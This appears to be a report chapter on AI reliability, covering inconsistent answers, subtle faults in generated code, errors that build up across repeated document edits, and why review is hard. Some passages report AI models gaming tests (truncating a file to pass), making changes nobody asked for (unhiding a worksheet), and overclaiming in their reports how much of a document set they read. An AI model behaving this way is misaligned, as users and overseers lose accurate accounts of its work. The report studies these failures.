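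Repeating the same question lowered the top five models' average score only slightly, from 96.9% on one try to 95.5% on four. Most of the fall to 86% came from requiring four different questions to be right at once, so it does not mean that a leading model changes its answer to a simple question 14% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra almost always got a given question right on every try or wrong on every try, while the weaker models varied much more.

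Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. The other half came from inconsistency between runs, on questions that the model got right in some runs and wrong in others. Users would struggle to predict the consistent failures because, among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one problem question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three caused few problems, so a user who tried one of those three would have trusted the model too much on the fourth.

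About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element 40% of the time, so a reader would have to count again to notice the error.

More reasoning made answers more consistent on text tasks but barely helped on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its 16-answer score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

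These figures don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a test panel had failed it. The exam therefore contains an unusually large share of questions that models tend to get wrong. The figures also don't prove that people are more reliable. People who tried the original questions were right 91% of the time, which is below the best models' score, and the reviewer attributed all of their mistakes to slips rather than unclear questions. Nobody asked them to answer the variants or repeat the test, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

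### Agents on longer tasks

Agents take many steps, so they have more chances to go wrong, and their results vary more than answers to short questions do. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, ran each task three times. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 26 and all three times on 15. On another group of 18 tasks, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right all three times.

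The choice of measure can change which model looks better. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents incomplete or ambiguous instructions. When a constraint was ambiguous, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 both succeeded at least once in three runs on 49.0% of tasks, but GLM-5.3 succeeded in all three on 31.3% and GPT-Sol on 25.5%. When the goal was ambiguous, GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once on 52.6% of tasks and a model labelled DS-Flash on 51.6%, but DS-Flash succeeded every time on 15.1% and GLM-5.3 on 11.5%.

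A single run can also produce a misleading ranking. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555. Chance could explain a gap that small, and the benchmark added two more rounds to check it. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the best-of-four result was higher than the average of the four runs in all 76 configurations it compared. The best can never be lower than the average, but the gap can be large. It was 19.4 points for the MiniMax model with the agent program OpenCode on a set of software bugs. A company that advertised its best run would be promising much more than customers usually get.

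### Has consistency risen as fast as accuracy?

On agent tasks, consistency has not kept pace with accuracy, at least through mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing and work with files. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at 0 where that setting was available. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, a score that combines consistency with two other qualities, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency was among the parts that improved least.

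Princeton's result page *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. For the model's successor, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.829. Over five runs, a consistency of 0.829 means that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tasks had mixed results. The test has only 26 tasks, however, so making one unstable task stable would raise the consistency score by about 0.03, which is about the difference between the two models.

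Part of the lag comes from how consistency is scored. Constant failure counts as consistent, so a weak agent can start with a high score and have little room to improve. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent is right 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. The most accurate is right 80.0% of the time but scores only slightly higher, at 0.85, so comparing consistency scores alone would miss the large difference in accuracy.

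Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Their computing use varied a lot too, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to tackle a task. Pinhanez and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were more consistent on multiple-choice questions, where there is little room for different approaches.

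Later models answer short questions more consistently. In the results from Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 89.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 80.7% correctly on all four, a gap of 9.2 points. The gap for Claude Fable 5.2 was 3.8 points. For GPT-6 Astra it was 3.1 points, and for GPT-6.2 Astra it was 0.4, although single-try accuracy rose by only one point between those two models. Rabanser and colleagues' study doesn't include any of these four models, so it can't show whether the later ones are also more consistent on long agent tasks.

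## Errors that are hard to see in generated code

Programmers check generated code mainly by running it and by using tests, which give the program a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. Subtle faults get past both checks and remain in the code when it goes into use.

### Why generated code fails quietly

A model writes code that is probable given the request and the programs in its training data. Most of those programs worked, so generated code usually runs and has sensible names and a familiar layout. It is harder to tell whether the code does what the user wanted, because requests leave out many details. "Charge a late fee after 30 days" could mean 30 days after the invoice date or after the invoice is delivered, and the fee could apply once or every month. The model fills these gaps with plausible guesses. Unless the output includes a question or a note about the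 choice, code based on a wrong guess looks as finished as code based on a right one.

Tests reveal only some of these mistakes. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this using two sets, the behaviour that the tests check (T) and the behaviour that the request requires (P). Normally T ⊆ P, meaning that the request requires everything the tests check and may require more. A program that passes every test can still have faults anywhere in P \ T, the required behaviour that no test checks.

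Developers also use tests to train models, by rewarding code that passes. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, suggest that this may be why models so often write code that works but is insecure. A program can also pass a test without doing the job. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a test checked only that a compressed file was shorter than an earlier one. The generated code passed by cutting the end off the file, which ruined it.

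### A billing function that passes its tests

Suppose a firm asks a model for a function, a reusable piece of code, that applies this rule: customers have 30 days from the invoice date to pay, and after that they owe a 2% late fee, rounded to the nearest cent. The model writes the function below, and someone at the firm adds two tests at the bottom.

```python
from datetime import date

def amount_due(price_cents, invoice_date, payment_date):
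    days_taken = (payment_date - invoice_date).days
    if days_taken < 30:
        late_fee = 0
    else:
        late_fee = round(price_cents * 2 / 100)
    return price_cents + late_fee

# Two tests: a $100 invoice dated March 1, 2026
assert amount_due(10000, date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 3, 11)) == 10000
assert amount_due(10000, date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 4, 15)) == 10200
```

Amounts are in cents, so 10000 means $100. The function counts the days between the invoice and the payment, charges no fee if there are fewer than 30, and otherwise adds 2%. Two tests, both of which pass, check that a customer who pays on March 11 owes $100 and that one who pays on April 15 owes $102.

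A customer who pays on March 31 has taken exactly 30 days and is on time. But 30 is not less than 30, so the function adds the fee and charges $102. The line should have `<=` (less than or equal to) where it has `<`. A reader who skims the code will see the right number in the right place. This test would expose the fault:

```python
assert amount_due(10000, date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 3, 31)) == 10000
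```

Now suppose the firm finds the mistake and sends the same request again. The model writes nearly the same function, with these lines in the middle:

```python
    if days_taken <= 30:
        late_fee = 0
    else:
        late_fee = price_cents * 2 // 100
```

The deadline is now correct, but the `//` sign divides and throws away the remainder, so the function always rounds the fee down. On a late invoice for $49.99, 2% is 99.98 cents. The fee should be $1.00, and the function charges $0.99. The two original tests pass, and so does the March 31 test, because 2% of $100 is a whole number of cents. Exposing the rounding fault takes a different price:

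```python
assert amount_due(4999, date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 4, 15)) == 5099
```

The function with the wrong deadline passes this test because it rounds correctly. A reviewer who learned from the deadline mistake and checked carefully for it would still accept the function with the rounding mistake.

### How the risk grows with length

Longer code gives faults more chances to occur. If each line has a probability r of containing a fault, and faults in different lines are independent, the chance that n lines contain at least one is

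1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At an illustrative rate of 0.1%, or one fault per 1,000 lines on average, a 100-line program has about a 10% chance of containing at least one fault. The chance rises to 39% for 500 lines and 86% for 2,000 lines.

Real faults aren't independent. A line that compares two dates is more likely to be wrong than a line that prints a heading, and one misunderstanding can put the same fault in several places. If faults always came in groups of five, the 500 lines would still contain half a fault on average, but the chance that they contain any would fall to about 10%, and a program with any faults would have at least five.

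Agents also copy faults from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair required the same piece of code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one task than in the other. The agents' solutions were secure 35 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. The five models tested included two recent ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In a separate experiment, insecure code in unrelated applications within the same project lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

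The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked them to look for bugs in their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time. Telling agents to be careful about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

### Missed cases and ignored requirements

The March 31 payment is a boundary case, an input at the edge of a rule. Other kinds of unusual input also cause errors. One task in Yao and colleagues' study was to assign values to a list in reverse order, and the request allowed a list to be replaced by its own reverse. The generated code copied items one at a time into the same list it was reading from, so it would turn 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 1 by overwriting the 3 before using it. The official tests only copied from a separate list, where the code works.

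To find out how common such faults are, Yao and colleagues had an AI agent audit 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. The solutions came from Claude Opus versions 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each solution, the agent listed what the task required and wrote new tests for anything the solution seemed to miss. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the tested behaviour. About a third of the solutions failed at least one such test.

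| Benchmark | Solutions that passed the official tests | Share of these that broke a requirement | Success rate before and after the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7%, 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4%, 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6%, 33.2% |

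More than half of the solutions came from DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark. The rate is much lower on SWE-bench Verified, probably because its tasks are smaller. It consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes most of the fixes as simple.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), an earlier study of bug fixes, found that 29.6% of patches (proposed changes to a program) that passed the tests behaved differently from the human fix. Different behaviour isn't always wrong. According to Yao and colleagues, reviewers confirmed that 28.6% of the differing patches they examined were incorrect, but could not determine whether most of the others were correct. If the patches they examined were typical, at least 8% of all the passing patches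 were wrong, which is close to the 7.6% in the table.

The count in the table depends on how an AI reviewer read each task, and some tasks were unclear. Tests can also reject correct solutions because, as OpenAI points out, those in open-source projects often check for one particular change.

Agents can run tests too, but their code can pass those tests and still be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B in which the agent had seen a test pass. Even when the agent had run the file where the benchmark keeps its hidden tests, 28% of the patches failed those tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, found that only one fix in nine included a test of speed. Most of the tests in accepted fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked.

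Another common fault is a function that accepts an input and then ignores it. This may be harmless, or it may mean that a billing function takes a customer's discount and never applies it. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that older AI models wrote from the same descriptions. In the C programming language, the human functions had about 17,000 unused inputs and DeepSeek-Coder's had about 88,000.

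### Wrong library calls and swallowed errors

Models sometimes use parts of a library (a collection of ready-made code) that don't exist. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a model that invented a setting called CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM while updating audio code. A program normally stops when it reaches an invented name, so this error is often easy to notice, but it stays hidden if the line runs only rarely, for example when a payment fails. A call that exists but belongs to another version of the library can be harder to catch, because it may run and do something slightly different. *LibEvoBench* (2026) therefore counts calls from the wrong version separately from invented ones.

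Invented calls are one of the few kinds of fault specific to AI-generated code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that most other kinds also occur in code written by people. Few of the studies it covers identified invention as the cause of a bug, so nobody has a good estimate of how many bugs it causes.

Programs can also hide errors. When something goes wrong, a program normally raises an exception, a signal that stops the program unless some part of the code handles the problem. Code that swallows an exception catches the signal and continues without reporting the error. For example, if an invoice had no date, the billing function might charge no fee and show no error message.

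A related fault in C is calling a function that can fail and not checking whether it did. Improta and colleagues' analysis tool found 17,010 such calls in DeepSeek-Coder's 280,518 C functions. Humans make this kind of mistake too. In Python, the researchers' security tool flagged missing checks for unusual conditions 13,157 times in human code and only 1,539 times in code from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a personal-assistant system, built on language models, in which error signals failed to reach a person in usable form at least 28 times over eight weeks. Nearly all of the system's 4,286 tests kept passing, and people discovered about 70% of the failures by looking at the output. In the worst cases, a language model turned an error into a fluent, believable report. The 70% figure comes from a single system and may not hold elsewhere.

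### Security flaws in code that works

Security flaws are especially hard to see because they affect only people who attack the program. For everyone else it works correctly.

Wu and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 450 tasks. For each task, they removed code that contained a real security flaw and asked an agent to write a replacement, without mentioning security. Depending on the model, 74% to 91% of the solutions worked. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack the original flaw had allowed on only 25% of the tasks.

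In one task, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports files from users. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault they revealed. The finished code passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests but failed all four of its security tests. The code read each file with a standard function that creates any kind of object the file specifies, which lets an attacker choose what the server creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of that function and passed every test.

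The models did best on flaws that careful programming prevents anyway. They avoided 34% of flaws in handling memory but less than 1% of those that reveal private information. A programmer can see from the code that a list holds only ten items, but has to be told which users may see which data. A one-sentence reminder to write secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 25% to 46% and barely changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

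These results probably make everyday code look worse than it is, because Wu and colleagues chose places where people had already made a security mistake and favoured the difficult ones. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gaps on 119 short tasks, based on 100 programs per task from each of 32 models. Among the newest large models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

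Newer models generally wrote safer code. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by about 18 percentage points. With Google's models, however, the share that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that worked and were secure rose by about as much, so users of the newer model still get about as many insecure programs that appear to work.

Some flaws barely changed from one generation to the next. Nearly every model wrote code that copied a user's text into a log file without removing line breaks, so an attacker could add fake entries to the log. A newer flaw appeared in code that searches for a user's words. Earlier models wrote code that treated the words as plain text, but the newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated them as a search pattern, and an attacker can write a pattern that keeps the computer busy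 for a very long time. A firm that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume its old security checks are still sufficient.

Security flaws can remain in generated code even when the only task is to fix them. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent programs with GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, on security tasks. In 170 of 1,030 runs, they confirmed a security flaw in code that had passed its functional checks. About half of these solutions left out a necessary protection, and nearly a third introduced a new flaw. One agent had to repair code that let outsiders run commands on a computer. It limited the input length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous line. The code passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs.

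### Would maintainers accept the code?

A project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, may reject a patch even if it passes every test. The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those.

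METR used that 68% as its standard, so a model scores 50% if maintainers would accept 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests.

Not all of these patches were wrong. Maintainers rejected some because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

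METR tested five models released in 2024 or 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Later models may well do better, but Yao and colleagues found a one-third failure rate in 2026 models, which suggests that passing tests is still weak evidence on larger tasks.

Tests are also poor at detecting unneeded changes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 patches that had passed their tests. When the researchers removed all of those edits, 99.8% of the patches still passed. Such edits may do no harm, but a reviewer has to read them.

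### Is human code any better?

People also write faulty code, so the rates above need to be compared with those for human code. In the largest such comparison, Improta and colleagues ran the same analysis tools on human and AI versions of each function and counted the functions that produced at least one warning.

| Language and type of warning | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
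| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python, defects | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java, defects | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C, defects | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Python, security | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, security | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C, security | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Code from all three AI models had more security warnings than human code in Python and Java, but fewer of the serious memory warnings in C. Defects depended more on the choice of model than on whether a human or an AI wrote the code. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, so if the same share of functions have warnings, the AI code has roughly twice as many warnings per line.

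A warning isn't always a real fault. Nearly half of the human Python warnings came from one rule about using a library's internal parts, which experienced programmers often break on purpose. The AI models are also old. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and the small gpt-oss-20B for C. Improta and colleagues later tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from a set they had chosen because it produced many warnings. Its code had defects on about two thirds of the tasks and security warnings on about a third, but those shares don't apply to ordinary tasks.

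Studies of real projects also give mixed results. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found that AI-written changes fixed slightly more style and design problems than they introduced, but introduced more correctness and security problems than they fixed. More than 100,000 of the introduced problems were still in the code by February 2026, though that total would grow with the amount of AI code even if its quality stayed the same.

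*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), which covers 180 million projects, has more favourable results. Developers undid changes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32% less often than human changes. Changes from all three agents compared also came just before a bug fix to the same file less often than chance would predict. This is good evidence that agents' code doesn't break much more often than human code. It is weaker evidence about subtle errors, because developers undo or repair only the faults they notice, and they may give agents easier work. The billing function that charges $102 on March 31 would count as a success by both measures until a customer complained.

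## Errors that build up in long documents

Programmers can run generated code to test it, but most office documents have no equivalent check. A ledger or contract with a wrong figure opens and prints like a correct one. Errors can build up with each edit, because a model often rewrites the whole document, including the parts the user wanted to keep. If each rewrite damaged 0.5% of the lines at random and nobody repaired them, a 200-line ledger would have about 19 damaged lines after 20 rewrites.

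In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research measured how much damage real models do in delegated work. Their test, DELEGATE-52, has a model edit the same document 20 times with nobody correcting the results.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

To score an edited document, researchers normally need a correct version for comparison, and writing thousands of these by hand would be very expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with another that reverses it. For example, they give a model the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, and ask it to split the ledger into one file for each category of expense. In a new session, with no record of the first, they give the model those files and ask it to merge them into one ledger in date order. If the model does both tasks perfectly,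 the merged ledger will match the original, so the researchers only have to compare the two.

For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the contents and scores how well they match, from 0 to 100%, because a plain text comparison would count harmless differences as errors. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

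DELEGATE-52 has 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting and Python programming to crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, 5 to 10 reversible edits, and related files that the model doesn't need. The researchers had each of 19 models make ten round trips, or 20 edits, with each edit applied to the output of the previous one.

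### How much the models lost

The table shows six of the 19 models. A large drop is a loss of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large drop | Share of loss from large drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% | 86% |
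| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% | 96% |

The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits. The average loss for all 19 models was 50%. Early scores predicted later ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits, but Kimi K2.5 finished 16 points ahead.

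The losses slowed but continued when the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, and GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7%. Part of the slowdown probably comes from repetition, because each environment has at most ten pairs of edits and the models had to repeat them. In a side test on a smaller set of documents, GPT-5.4 finished at 87% when it repeated a single pair of edits and at 67% when the edits varied.

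Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models finishing without loss. This is compatible with the high rate of faults in newly written code, because DELEGATE-52 measures whether existing content survives editing. Models generally did better with repetitive, structured text than with prose. After a single round trip, GPT-5.2 averaged 97% on science and engineering documents and 90% on everyday ones such as calendars. The researchers call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 11 of the 52 fields.

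GPT-5.4 made more errors per line when editing longer documents. Laban and colleagues had it make the same edits to documents from five fields in six lengths. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of 10,000. The score is a share of the content, so a constant error rate per line would have given about the same score at every length. The losses were roughly equivalent to 90 tokens in the shortest documents and 4,000 in the longest.

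With only five documents at each length, the individual scores are noisy. After two edits, the 6,000-token documents scored higher than the 1,000-token ones. After 20 edits, however, the score fell with each increase in length. Unneeded files also lowered scores more as edits accumulated. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score in the main test by less than half a point after two edits and by 6 points after 20.

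### A few large failures

In most round trips the document came back almost unchanged, but in a few it lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. These large drops account for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. The averages make the loss look like a steady build-up of small errors, as in the 200-line ledger.

Few documents resemble the average. Only 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a large drop, but these drops lowered its average across all runs by 19 points. The affected runs must therefore have lost an average of about 50 points each from large drops. A user of that model would most likely have finished with a lightly damaged document, but had a better than one in three chance of finishing with a badly damaged one.

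This pattern makes early checks misleading. By the sixth edit, 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had already had a large drop. About a quarter of the remaining runs had one during the next 14 edits, so a user who carefully checked the first six results and found no serious damage would still have faced that risk.

### Deleted and altered content

Laban and colleagues separated deletion from alteration by counting the items missing from the edited document. If a ledger has 100 entries, the edited version has 96, and the score is 80%, four points of the 20-point loss count as deletion and the other 16 as alteration. By this measure, deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

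The method can mistake deletion for alteration. If a model drops one entry and invents another, the number of entries stays the same and the whole error counts as alteration. The researchers also sorted individual failures by type, and the difference between models was smaller. Deletion made up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. Both methods indicate that the strongest models mostly alter content. Their results differ for the weakest models, perhaps because the second method counts a file that breaks off halfway as one failure, however much text is missing.

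Altered content is harder to notice than missing content because the document keeps its length and shape. Someone who knows that a ledger should have 100 entries can discover that four are missing by counting. But if a train fare of $48.50 comes back as $84.50, the number of entries is right and the amount is plausible. A reader who knows the correct total could still catch the error by adding up the entries. If the model instead moves the fare from travel to office supplies, the total is also right, and only a comparison with the original ledger or the receipt will reveal the mistake.

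An AI reviewer may miss such errors even when it has the original. Laban and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 both versions of thousands of documents and asked it to rate how closely their meanings matched. When the two versions were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from the specialised programs. AI reviewers tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents looked so similar to the originals.

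### How realistic the test is

The method tests a request that people rarely make, an edit followed by its reverse. It leaves out edits that can't be reversed, such as cutting a report down to one page. It also scores the two edits together, so it can't show which one caused the damage.

The reversal itself probably doesn't explain the losses. Laban told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the models aren't told whether a step is forward or backward, so they process each one as an ordinary request. Leaving an edit half done could even raise a model's score, because there is less to undo. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to check 12,409 edits for this problem. It rated 94% as attempting at least part of the task and 17% as attempting only part. The scores may therefore be slightly too high.

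The absence of a human in the test is a more serious limitation. In an office, someone who noticed that half a ledger had vanished would go back to the previous version, and later edits would start from a good copy. Because most of the loss came from a few large failures, a person who caught those could prevent most of it. Nobody has measured how many of these failures a typical user would catch, and the strongest models' failures are mostly hard to see.

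The main test also gave the models no tools, so they had to write out every file in full. When four OpenAI models repeated it with a basic program that let them read files, write files and run code, they scored 6 points lower on average, and GPT-5.4 scored 3 points lower. They had to process two to five times as much text, and they still wrote out many files themselves instead of using code. The test also left out jobs that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where tools help most.

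After the paper attracted wide discussion, the researchers clarified their claims in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long delegated work with little human checking. It measures whether content survives, not whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user. They say they are not arguing against using AI in professional work. They also restate the main result as a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models, matching the range for the study's five best, and less than 1% for Python.

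The researchers add that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and the researchers give no measurements of them.

### Newer models and better tools

Models have improved quickly on DELEGATE-52. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came 16 months later. Laban told VentureBeat that models could soon reach the top of the scale if that pace continued. Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since April 2026, so the best available evidence on them comes from other editing tests.

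Better tools can help agents complete many more document tasks correctly. In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 210 tasks with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. A program checked whether each agent had made the requested changes and left certain other parts alone. GPT-5.5 completed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed set of document commands, 52.4% with a command line, and 67.1% in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with written guidance for each file type. Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up and might well have found smaller losses with a better one.

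The *DocOps* results also complicate Laban's advice to build narrow tools for each kind of file, because the agents restricted to ready-made document commands did worst. Such tools are probably useful only if the agent can also write its own programs for whatever they don't cover. Even the best set-up failed a third of the tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that agents accepted plausible-looking results without checking the underlying calculations, and that they sometimes turned tables and formulas into plain text.

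Checking by AI can also add errors. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested a separate checker, Jev, that can reject a model's work and send it back for revision. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 87.9% of the time without the checker and 81.1% with it. One task required some cells to stay blank. Jev flagged the blanks, so the model filled them with the word "Keep" and failed the task. The checker raised the success rate of a weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, from 60.0% to 66.4%, but lowered the rates of the other five models. Adding a checking step therefore doesn't guarantee fewer errors, although a better checker might help all six models.

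### Hidden changes in office files

Office files can go wrong in ways that a plain text document can't, because much of their content is hidden. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested three commercial agents on 170 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. Each task specified what had to change and what had to stay the same. Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, passed 42 of 50 easy tasks, 44 of 70 medium ones and none of the 50 hard ones, which required matching changes in three files. The other two agents, WorkBuddy and Doubao, also failed every hard task, although the agents produced a complete set of valid files for between 92% and 100% of the hard tasks.

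Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks, but it failed eight of them because it also made a hidden worksheet visible. A user who checked only the cell they had asked about would have found the right value. The extra change might be harmless, or it might reveal a list of salaries to everyone who receives the file.

Some of WorkBuddy's errors on the medium tasks had more obvious consequences. In one spreadsheet, it replaced a formula for an average with the current result, which was correct that day but would not update when the data changed. In another file, it changed a rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late, but left a flight with a 15-minute delay marked as on time. In a third, it changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance and dropped the condition that the invoice had to be compliant. In each case, the figure or rule the user had asked about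 looked right.

The score of zero on the hard tasks overstates the failure, because one failed check fails the whole task. With partial credit, Codex earned an average of 51 points out of 100. The 50 tasks are also variations on four business scenarios, and no independent reviewers judged whether people would have accepted the files. But *WordEval* (2026), a test of eight agent systems on specially made Word documents, found that many struggled even with single edits, and that the strongest also scored lower when it had to combine several.

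*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 often fixed a bug in code but changed much more of the program than necessary. Its excess changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7, so a model can repair code well without rewriting so much of it.

An agent's report on a set of documents can also give a false impression of how much the agent read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed collections of files. Agents that used helper agents read more of the material, but when a review was incomplete, the report still misled the reader about its coverage. This kind of error is harder to detect than a wrong figure, which a reader can check against its source. If a report on 40 contracts mentions no problems in the last ten, the reader would need a record of which files the agent read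 to tell whether it found no problems or never opened them.

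## Why reviewing generated work is hard

Reviewers of AI output have to look for errors without knowing whether there are any. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But reviewers can easily miss subtle errors, and a regenerated file can contain new errors in parts they have already approved.

### The steps of a review

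Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 real code reviews. In 23 of them, the reviewer gathered background, then inspected the code, then made a decision. Across these stages, a reviewer has to understand the task, work out how the output does it, choose what to check, check it, and decide. The billing function that charges a late fee after 30 days shows what can go wrong at each step.

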